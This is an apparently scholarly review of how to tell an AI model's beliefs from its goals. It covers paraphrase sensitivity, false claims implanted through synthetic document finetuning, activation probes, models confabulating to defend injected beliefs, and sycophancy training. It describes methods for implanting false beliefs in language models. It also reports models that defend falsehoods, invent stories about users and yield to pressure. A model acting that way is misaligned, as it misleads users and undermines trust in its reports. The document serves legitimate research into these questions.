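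### How often wording matters

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how paraphrasing a question affects the answers of 13 models. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and discarded any paraphrase that failed automatic checks for identical meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both versions had the same meaning. The researchers also set each model to always choose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not explain a change in its answer.

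Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points, but individual answers were much less steady. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings of each question. The two results differed on 14% of questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. On 30% of questions, the result varied with the wording. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally steadier, but their results still varied. None of the 13 models tested is a current frontier model, so the rates today are probably lower.

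*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier work comes from rigid scoring. A scoring program that expects "B" may mark a model wrong for writing out the correct option in full. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a benchmark of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. A researcher testing persistence could likewise record a change of answer when only the format has changed.

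Steady accuracy doesn't show that individual answers are steady. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates. That figure may overstate consistency, because a question counts as consistent if the model gets it wrong every time, even with different wrong answers. A persistence test depends on individual answers, so the 27% of questions whose verdicts changed matter a great deal.

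### A baseline without counter-evidence

A tester can correct for this by measuring how often answers change when the questions are reworded without counter-evidence. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions. Then 40 answers change when the tester rewords the questions and adds counter-evidence, and 22 change when the tester only rewords them. Subtracting 22 from 40 leaves 18, so the evidence accounts for fewer than half of the 40 changes.

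Subtraction slightly understates the effect, because the evidence would also have changed some of the 22 answers that the wording changed anyway. If the two influences are independent, and e is the share of answers that the evidence would change by itself, then

e + (1 − e) × 0.22 = 0.40

which gives an e of about 0.23. Either way, the calculation describes the whole set of questions and doesn't identify which answers responded to evidence. To judge a single answer, the tester has to ask that question in many wordings both before and after the evidence. If the model says yes to nine of ten versions before and two of ten after, something has moved. If it says yes to six and then five, it has neither clearly given way nor clearly persisted.

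*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline of this kind. The researchers gave models dilemmas with two options, including medical triage and Supreme Court cases, then retold each one with a slant towards the option the model had not chosen. In one example about moderating an online post, "harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, retellings that appealed to different values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, while plain paraphrases changed 18% to 21.5%. Subtracting each model's paraphrase rate leaves an effect of 15 to 26 percentage points.

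More vivid descriptions of an option changed 9% to 17% of decisions, but paraphrases changed 11% to 18.5%, so vividness had no effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The value-laden retellings had a larger effect, which is harder to interpret. Automatic checks rated the retellings as faithful to the facts, but calling an idea "contested" instead of "harmful" arguably gives the model different information, which could make a change of answer reasonable.

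Huang and Zhang use a stricter control. They replay a conversation twice, once with the user's pushback and once with only that line deleted. They measure the effect of the pushback as the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it. On some of their arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with the pushback deleted. A persistence test without this control would count those changes as responses to the evidence.

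The control must also keep the model's first answer in the conversation. Huang and Zhang found that a model generally changes its answer less often when it can see its earlier one than when it answers afresh. A tester who measured the baseline in new conversations would therefore tend to overestimate the noise and subtract too much.

### Beliefs that belong to a context

Averaging answers over rewordings of a question assumes that a model has one underlying state and that wording only affects how the model reports it. But a model might have a separate answer for each context, with no shared state behind them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that language models' beliefs depend on context far more than people's or animals' do, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play along.

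In one of its experiments, a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, although strong evidence could make it drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. The researchers also tried prompts from MASK, a benchmark for dishonesty, which cast the model in roles such as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. When they told it to stop roleplaying and describe itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. They suggest that the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself, while the MASK prompts only gave it a role to play.

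It is plausible that Gemini believed it was Qwen, but this reading depends on treating persistence as a sign of belief. Under a persistence test, Gemini's refusal to give up the claim would instead count as a sign that it wanted to be Qwen. The researchers rejected the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because an instruction to pretend should then have worked as well. That counts against simple obedience, but a model might interpret "you are" as a stricter instruction than "pretend".

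In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for the difference in the model's activations. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and tested claims that were widely accepted then but are now known to be false, for example that light travels through a luminiferous aether. A probe scored how closely the model's activations resembled those for true statements, on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

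With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B claimed the character's identity every time, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Training it on 300 answers in character raised the score of the outdated claims by just 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook, raised it by 0.12. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the model defended the outdated claims 62% of the time after the thorough training and 14% after the simpler training. Sturgeon and colleagues count that defence as evidence that the model had absorbed the claims, which is again the opposite of the conclusion a persistence test would support.

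These results suggest that a model can play a character without adopting the character's beliefs, but the separation isn't complete. Even with a prompt alone, scores fell less for false claims the character would have accepted than for equally false claims he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may detect something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself.

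If a chatbot affirms the aether when playing Darwin and denies it when answering as an assistant, a tester has no obvious way to decide which answer is the model's own, since it takes no actions that could settle the matter. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says that questioning is often enough to establish what a model believes *in a particular context*, provided that its answers agree across rephrasings. Even this can fail if the model is lying, because a competent liar will also be consistent. A tester should at least keep the role fixed throughout a test and report the result for that role, since otherwise a change of role could look like a response to evidence.

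### One number behind many answers

People's answers are sometimes inconsistent too. Someone may call an event 60% likely and still turn down a bet on it at good odds. We don't usually conclude that she has no opinion about it. Smolin and Wilder therefore require only that the hidden number they infer predict a model's answers to their 16 questions about a case.

Three of these prompts asked how likely something was, such as a patient having kidney disease. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, and 12 of these were in groups of three, where all three prompts should get the same answer. One prompt in a group instructed the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. In the third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone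 who cared only about the expected result would say yes to all three whenever the probability was above 20%.

Let z be the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no prompt j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P(yes to j | z) = αj + βj × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so a probability of 50% has a logit of 0. The number βj, which must be positive, sets how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and αj sets how readily the model says yes to that prompt in general. The model's numerical probability estimates are assumed to scatter around z itself, which ties z to the ordinary probability scale.

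The equation shows how wording can change an answer without changing the belief. Suppose z is 0.3, whose logit is about −0.85, and β is 2 for both a screening decision and a bet. If α is 2.2 for the screening decision, the logit of a yes is 2.2 − 1.7 = 0.5, and the model recommends screening about 62% of the time. If α is 0.8 for the bet, the logit is −0.9, and the model accepts it about 29% of the time. A tester who asked about screening before presenting the evidence and about the bet afterward would often see the answer change from yes to no even if z stayed at 0.3.

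Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases and tested the predictions on others. They inferred z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses well and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in them (R-squared). For weaker models, they explained much less.

One number should not predict so well if each wording produced an unrelated answer. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the equation to two ways of posing a decision, such as thresholds and costs, and applied it to the third. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest ones. For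 capable models, these results are good evidence that much of the variation between wordings comes from how a model turns a belief into an answer.

A model's belief may still differ between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage preceded them. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict those given after another, so a model seems to bring part of a belief to every conversation and form the rest during it.

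The study covers only unknowns with two possible values and one-time decisions with no later consequences. None of the 16 prompts assigns a character or tries to talk the model out of its view, so the results don't show that the model draws on the same belief when it answers as the assistant and as Darwin. The study also uses "belief" in a purely predictive sense.

A persistence tester could still use the method by estimating z before and after the counter-evidence instead of comparing two answers. With the best models, this may not take 16 prompts, because one direct request for a probability recovered more than 90% of the full set's predictive performance. The single request recovered much less with weaker models. In the older models that Huang, Kwak and An tested, asking for confidence often made answers easier to overturn.

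## Answers trained not to move

Training can also produce answers that almost no argument will change. The most informative cases are those in which researchers deliberately implant a false claim, because they know where the model's answer came from and can check whether it behaves like a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims, including one that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is about 350°F.

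Slocum and colleagues mainly used synthetic document finetuning (SDF). For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model expanded this into 40,000 textbook passages, news articles, academic papers and other documents that presupposed the claim. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This procedure did not reward the model for defending the claim or for getting anyone to act on it.

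The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

- Nine were egregious, meaning that they conflicted with basic knowledge. The cake claim was one, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- Five were subtle technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Five concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. One was that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, when in fact they voted to keep them.
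- Five concerned events after the cutoff, about which the model had no contrary information.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also put each claim in a persuasive system prompt, using the best of 20 versions, and edited the model's stored associations directly. Direct editing worked poorly throughout.

### Using the claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model does more than repeat an implanted claim by setting it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss heat safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Models trained with SDF usually relied on the implanted claim, though less consistently when it was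 egregious. One model's belief about gravity affected its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

The maintenance estimate is particularly useful for telling a belief from a wish. Someone who wished bakers used hotter ovens, but knew they didn't, would base the estimate on 350°F. A model that bases it on 450°F is treating the claim as a fact about existing bakeries.

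These tasks also help rule out an entrenched disposition. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents. These models answered direct questions about the claim almost as reliably, but were much less likely to use it in related tasks. A tester who only asked for the oven temperature would miss this difference. SDF models also gave the implanted answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

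*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small independent replication of an earlier SDF experiment. Its writer trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents saying that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. Before this training, the model almost never gave answers that fitted the claim. After it, the results were close to those the earlier experiment found for egregious claims.

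### Standing up to challenge

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in several ways. In one test, they used a system prompt to warn the model that its training had included something false and to tell it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, they showed the model a passage containing the claim and asked it to identify what was false. In a third, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns.

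Most of the implanted claims survived all three. The warning lowered belief only slightly, and in the debates the SDF models often tried to persuade their opponents, citing details from the invented world. After the warning, for example, the model trained on the Kansas claim still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. A model given the same claim in a system prompt reported the true result as soon as the warning appeared.

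Egregious claims were much less robust. Models often recognised them as false when asked to criticise a passage, and rarely preferred them when shown full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error in someone else's text. A simple yes or no to whether this model believes the law would be misleading, because the answer depends on the task.

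Lee found that room to reason let some models correct many of their own mistakes, but Slocum and colleagues saw no such benefit when they implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Even when they encouraged the model to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one transcript, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. Reasoning can correct a belief only if the model has something better to reason from, and the training had given it a lot of material that supported the false answer.

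The debates were a weaker test than they may sound. In the published Kansas transcript, most of the opponent's questions are about how such a narrow vote could have had such immediate legal effects. They give reason to doubt some details of the story but are hardly evidence about who won. Slocum and colleagues ran a better test by confronting models with established facts that contradicted the implanted claims. The models generally kept the claims and reconciled them with the facts, often by describing the matter as requiring a "nuanced understanding".

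### Evidence that gets through

Search results changed the same models' answers much more readily. When Slocum and colleagues gave the models a web search tool in a simulated setting, and the tool returned a detailed description of the true facts, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. The same kind of description had less effect when it came from a user, though its effect grew when the user presented it with more authority. It had the least effect in a system prompt.

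A persistence test would therefore class the implanted claims as goals if the tester used arguments and as beliefs if the tester used search results. Gemini 3's reversal over the date followed the same pattern. A model that can revise a claim when it receives better evidence also meets Helton's requirement for belief, even if it has resisted every argument so far.

However, the models' response to the search results doesn't show that they weighed the evidence well. When Slocum and colleagues gave the original, untrained model search results *supporting* a false claim, its answers moved towards the claim by a comparable amount for most kinds of fact. The models seem to give detailed search results a lot of weight, whether the claim they support is true or false. But this tendency concerns how the models respond to evidence, and it gives no reason to think that they wanted the implanted claims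 to be true.

The quality of the evidence also had little effect on whether the models took up the claims. Slocum and colleagues labelled the training documents as fake, and in one version explained exactly which parts were false. The labels weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Removing every sign of credible people and institutions from the documents also made little difference. I think a state formed with so little regard for evidence can still be a belief, because people also come to believe things just by hearing them often, and we normally call the results badly formed beliefs.

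### Two readings of the same persistence

Slocum and colleagues treat robustness to challenge as one of three signs of genuine belief, along with general use and internal representation. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they say synthetic document finetuning (SDF) "often (but not always) implants genuine beliefs". Under a persistence test, the same robustness would count as evidence of a goal.

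The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they compare belief with different things. Slocum and colleagues want to know whether a model believes a claim or is only going along with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim survives a challenge 70% of the time if the model believes it and 20% of the time if it is only going along. Survival is then decent evidence for belief over going along, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. But it is almost no evidence for a goal over a belief, because if goals survive 90% of the time, that ratio is only the 1.3 calculated earlier.

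A model may go along with a claim because of a goal, such as following instructions. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an untrained model to pretend a claim was true. It kept up the pretence under ordinary questioning but largely dropped it when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause someone real harm, it was also much less likely than an SDF model to repeat a false claim, at least for the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff.

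In these cases, the model that was pursuing a goal changed its answer and the model with the implanted belief did not, which is the reverse of what a persistence test expects. The pretending model stopped because of a new instruction or a risk of harm. The SDF model had no such reason to change, since it believed the false answer was the safe one. A defender of the test could fairly object that these are not proper trials, because neither a warning nor a risk of harm is evidence against the claim. But evidence wouldn't end a pretence either, since someone who is pretending already knows that the claim is false.

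SDF normally requires a separate round of training for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt, rather than just go along with it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it presupposed, and then tested the model on new claims.

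The belief rate measures how often the model acted on a claim without attributing it to the prompt, either in its answer or in its reasoning. The original model often acted on claims in the prompt but almost always attributed them, and its belief rate on simple questions was 0.09. Training on 100 claims raised the rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86.

The beliefs were still less robust than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. The new model kept to its claim more often than the original did, but less often than models trained on a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. This made it more resistant to pushback, though still less so than models trained with ordinary SDF. It also made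 the belief rate harder to interpret, because a model can learn not to mention the prompt without coming to believe what the prompt says. This is a serious problem for any measure of belief that developers also use as a training target.

### Looking for disbelief inside the model

If a model wanted a claim to be true but believed it was false, its internal activations should represent the claim as false. Probing those activations can therefore provide evidence about the model's beliefs and goals that its persistence can't.

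Slocum and colleagues trained the first of their two kinds of probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the implanted claims and their true counterparts. For most claims, apart from the most egregious, it tended to classify the implanted version as true and the real fact as false. This counts against the idea that the models knew the truth and were only defending a preferred falsehood.

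But the first probe gave similar results when the claim appeared only in a system prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned such claims under pressure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* raises a similar objection to measures of implanted belief in general. It takes the view that a system prompt doesn't make a model believe anything in the sense that matters, and argues that a measure indicating otherwise is faulty. One could instead say that a prompted model briefly holds a fragile belief in the claim. Either way, a probe that gives similar readings for the trained and prompted models doesn't explain why one defends the claim and the other gives it up.

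Slocum and colleagues designed the second probe to be less easily confounded. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics to separate true from false statements, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising recent or artificial training material.

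The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all five claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it, so it did not distinguish the most plausible claims from genuine knowledge. The model may not have disbelieved the claims the probe caught. Slocum and colleagues examined what such a probe was responding to and found features for hypothetical situations and for things being normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have detected the documents' style.

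Training on falsehoods may also interfere with the measurement. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that true and false statements become harder to separate with a simple probe after such training. Slocum and colleagues checked that their first probe still worked on other sets of true and false statements, which reduces this worry. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones. Some implanted claims might therefore persist partly because the model has become worse at rejecting fiction in general, though neither study tested this.

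Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They decoded the activations in its middle layers into words as it answered, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. The original model showed these signs clearly when given a false claim in its prompt, while the model they had trained showed about as few as it did for true statements. Yet the trained model gave up its claims under pushback more often than ordinary SDF models did. A model can apparently represent a claim as true and still abandon it easily, so internal signs of belief don't predict how well an answer will hold up under pushback.

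### Explaining the evidence away

A tester might hope to learn more from how a model resists counter-evidence. A model that reinterprets all contrary evidence, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy's articles, can look as though it has something to protect.

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, produced similar behaviour in six models that reason in writing before they answer. Ou altered each model's activations as it read a request, which made it respond as if the user had asked for something else. For instance, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would reason about quarks and write about a quark instead. When Ou made the models quote the request, they gave the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic.

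Telling the models the right topic hardly helped. For the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 97% of the poems still included the wrong topic after a message naming the right one, and only 3% were about the right topic alone.

Ou then read the reasoning of one of the models. When the warning named the right topic, the model made up a story about the user in 46% of cases, usually that the user had been confused or had corrected an earlier request. When one user asked about blockchain, the model wrote in its reasoning that "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", and then wrote about mitochondria. With vaguer warnings it made up such stories less often, and in most cases it stated the wrong topic without explaining the conflict.

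Ou describes these as beliefs that the models defend by confabulating, or inventing explanations without realising it. On this view, a model might have the ordinary goal of doing what the user asked, but a false belief about what that was. If you were certain someone had asked you for a poem about quarks, you might well take a later mention of cellphones as a slip or a change of mind. People with delusions can reinterpret evidence in the same way, as J.K. did with her heartbeat.

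The experiment doesn't fully establish this reading. Ou took the injected activity from models that were preparing to write about the wrong topic, so it may have carried something closer to an intention to write about quarks than a belief about the request. The false quotations fit a belief better, because an intention to write about quarks needn't make a model misreport what the user said. The injected activity may instead have simply made words about quarks more likely wherever the model might use them. That would be an entrenched disposition, and it could explain many of the cases in which the model told no story.

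Whichever explanation is right, elaborate excuses are poor evidence that a model was trying to protect the claim, because a false belief combined with an ordinary goal of being helpful would also produce them.

### When resistance to pressure becomes resistance to evidence

Developers can make a model stubborn without teaching it any particular claim. Models often give up correct answers when challenged, so an obvious remedy is to train them to stand firm. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how such training affects whether a model accepts good corrections.

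They used a conversation with two turns. The model first answers a question. If it is right, the user replies by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether the model is sure. If it is wrong, the user supplies a reference note containing evidence for the right answer. This gives two rates:

yielding rate = correct answers abandoned under pressure / answers that were correct at first

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / answers that were wrong at first

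A good model should have a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Ma and colleagues tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters on four sets of questions. Average yielding rates ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3-8B to 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, while average updating rates were all between 53.7% and 64.1%. Every model updated less on average when the user presented the contents of the note as a personal opinion.

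They then trained each model on pairs of better and worse responses. One set of pairs trained it to keep correct answers under pressure, another trained it to accept evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, after training on the pressure pairs alone and on the combined set. A fall is an improvement in the yielding column, and a rise is an improvement in the other two.

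| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER (checking factual claims) | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Combined | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA (mathematical reasoning) | Against pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Combined | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Against pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
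| | Combined | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure people and things) | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Combined | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model against pressure reduced its good corrections by a larger proportion than its bad retractions. The training examples only taught it to keep correct answers, but it seems to have learned to keep its answers more generally.

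This training would make persistence almost useless as evidence of a goal. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 79.9% of its wrong EX-FEVER answers after reading the note. A fall of 53.7 points would leave about 26%, although the estimate is rough because Ma and colleagues measured the starting rate and the change on different questions. If we count every uncorrected answer as persisting, the share of these factual answers that persist rises from about 20% to about 74%. If we again assume that goals persist 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of a goal falls from about 4.5 to 1.2.

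The trade-off doesn't always occur. On PopQA, training Llama-3.1-8B against pressure alone made it better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence, and combined training avoided the loss on EX-FEVER. Across the four models and four sets of questions, combined training improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 cases. It worked least well with Qwen3-8B, which yielded less than the others before training. Training against pressure alone made Qwen3-8B yield more on all four sets. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to accept evidence produced the reverse trade-off on AQuA, raising its updating rate by 15 points and its yielding rate by 11.7 points.

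Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding and updating are hard to separate because they rely on some of the same parts of the model. They estimated how much individual neurons and attention heads contributed to each behaviour and found that the most important ones overlapped substantially. The directions in the model's activations associated with the two behaviours were also positively aligned, so pushing a model away from one tends to push it away from the other. Shapira and colleagues found a similar partial overlap when they disabled individual weights.

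A model with a general readiness to change its answer would show this pattern, and training could reduce that readiness without teaching the model to distinguish pressure from evidence. Ma and colleagues tried to separate the model's responses to pressure and evidence by removing the part their directions shared before steering the model with those directions. On TruthfulQA, this made some models slightly more selective, but the gains varied by model.

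## Testing what a state responds to

A persistence test records whether an answer changes after counter-evidence, but a test of what makes it change would be more informative. A belief that responds to evidence should change a lot when the evidence is strong, a little when it is weak, and hardly at all when a user merely objects or rewords the question. Selectivity is the degree to which a system's answers change in response to evidence rather than pressure or wording. Ma and colleagues measured it coarsely by counting yielding and updating separately. Probabilities allow a finer measure, because Bayes' rule specifies how much they should change with each piece of evidence.

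The test has four steps.

1. **Find the starting point.** Ask for the probability of p in several wordings and average the answers.
2. **Vary the evidence.** Present evidence in steps, from worthless to very strong. Use a fresh copy of the conversation for each step, so that one piece of evidence can't influence the response to the next.
3. **Run the controls.** In further copies, replace the evidence with bare pushback, a rewording of the question, or an irrelevant passage of about the same length.
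4. **Compare the shifts.** Check each change against the one Bayes' rule prescribes, which for the rewording and the irrelevant passage is zero.

The irrelevant passage tests whether extra text alone can change an answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one in a coin-toss experiment in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They altered the activations of two small models so that the models predicted more or fewer heads than the tosses in the prompt supported. Sixteen new tosses removed at least three quarters of this shift, but a description of a town library left it in place. The models were therefore responding to the new tosses and not just to a longer prompt.

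### A worked update

Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.2, and a source that is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions reports that p is true. If the source is equally accurate on true and false claims, it would report p 80% of the time when p is true and 20% when p is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds of p start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the probability should become 0.5.

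Statisticians can express the strength of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibans. The unit is convenient because the values for independent pieces of evidence can be added. Two independent sources, each with a ratio of 4, provide about 12 decibans together, which should raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8.

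| How often the source is right | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Probability of p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 4 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 19 | 12.8 | 0.83 |

Suppose two models start at 0.2 and receive evidence from the 80% source. One stays at 0.2 and the other jumps to 0.9. A persistence test would class the first model's state as a goal and the second's as a belief, but neither model updated correctly. The first should have moved by 6 decibans and didn't move. The second moved by 15.6, which would be right for a source that is correct 97% of the time.

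Varying the source tests whether the second model responds to reliability. If it goes to 0.9 for every source in the table, including the one that is right only half the time, it does not. The pushback control matters just as much. Even if a model makes the ideal move from 0.2 to 0.5 when given evidence, it may not be responding to the evidence if a bare "are you sure?" produces the same shift.

Real models make both kinds of mistake. Shapira and colleagues found that models adopt answers more often from sources with better track records, which is a rough form of responsiveness. But new evidence can also erase a model's prior belief. In a diagnostic example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model's strong prior belief fell to 0.51, about a coin flip, after it saw new experimental evidence. Combining the prior with the same evidence by formula gave 0.74.

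### Evidence and the user's opinion

A tester often has no agreed figure for how strong a piece of evidence is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, got round this by using each model's own estimates. They asked six models how probable an outcome X was, how probable it was given some evidence E, and how likely E would be if X were true and if X were false. From these answers they calculated the probability that the model should have given:

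P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

This is the calculation from the worked example, with the model's own numbers in place of 0.8 and 0.2. It needs no answer key, so Atwell and colleagues could apply it to uncertain or subjective questions. Their tasks were to predict how an unfinished conversation would end, to judge whether an action was moral, and to judge whether people in a given country would find a behaviour acceptable.

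The models were asked for the probability of X given E in three ways: with no opinion stated, with a named person said to believe X, and with the user saying "I believe" X. The descriptive metric is the change in log-odds from one version to the next. The third-party version is a control, because anyone's opinion may carry some information. The last two rows show the smallest model after extra training.

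| Model | Change when another person believes X | Further change when the user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B with BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B with BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 |

If these are natural logarithms, a change of 1.16 turns a probability of 50% into 76%, while a change of 0.07 turns it into 52%. The two small Llama models' probabilities changed for the user but hardly at all for the other person. GPT-4o mini showed nearly the opposite pattern. Atwell and colleagues attribute the further change to sycophancy. That is the most likely explanation for the Llama models, although a user who describes a situation may also know more about it than a stranger identified by a first name.

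The normative metric measures whether a user's opinion moves the model's answer closer to the probability implied by its own estimates, or further away. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' answers had a root mean square error of 0.20 to 0.45 relative to that probability. Adding the opinion changed this error by only −0.03 to +0.06, because two effects nearly cancelled. The opinion increased the error when a model had already gone too far towards X, and usually reduced it when the model had not gone far enough. The first effect is partly arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high can only make it worse. The second means that a model that resists changing its answer can reach the right probability by deferring to the user.

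Atwell and colleagues also tried to train Llama 3.2 1B to update better. For BayesSFT, they picked 600 cases in which the model's answer came closest to the one its own estimates implied, and trained it to give those answers whether or not anyone had expressed an opinion. For BayesDPO, they trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one nearer to the implied probability. Both methods significantly reduced the error in all three versions of the question.

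The effect on selectivity is less clear. BayesSFT cut the extra influence of the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but the influence of the other person rose from almost nothing to 0.66. The trained model still shifted when somebody agreed with X, but the shift depended less on who that was. When the researchers averaged five answers to each question, BayesSFT raised the total shift towards the user's view from 0.51 to 0.77, whereas BayesDPO reduced it under both methods. The training target is also risky because it gives every opinion zero weight, and an expert's opinion deserves some. Ma and colleagues found that training against pressure can make a model ignore good corrections.

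### One experiment after another

The models in that study were mostly small. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested stronger ones on evidence from published biology. They built 96,000 hypotheses from data on the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. A model sees a hypothesis, then up to 16 related results one at a time, and states a probability after each. The experiment that directly tested the hypothesis stays hidden.

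In one example, the hypothesis is that a drug lowers a certain gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The evidence includes two results in which the drug raised that gene's activity in other cell lines. In its reasoning, a model treated these results as inconclusive evidence against the hypothesis, which it gave a probability of 0.2.

The models generally moved in the right direction. Every model raised its probability on average after supporting results, lowered it after opposing ones, and moved little after inconclusive ones. (The data on genetic variants contain no clearly opposing results.)

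Igoe and colleagues judged the size of the updates by comparing them with what turned out to be true. If a model's updates are the right size, the odds that the hypothesis is correct should be four times higher after a shift of 6 decibans than in cases where the model started from a similar probability and barely moved. They summarised this relation as a slope, where 1 means that the updates are the right size on average and a lower value means that they are too large.

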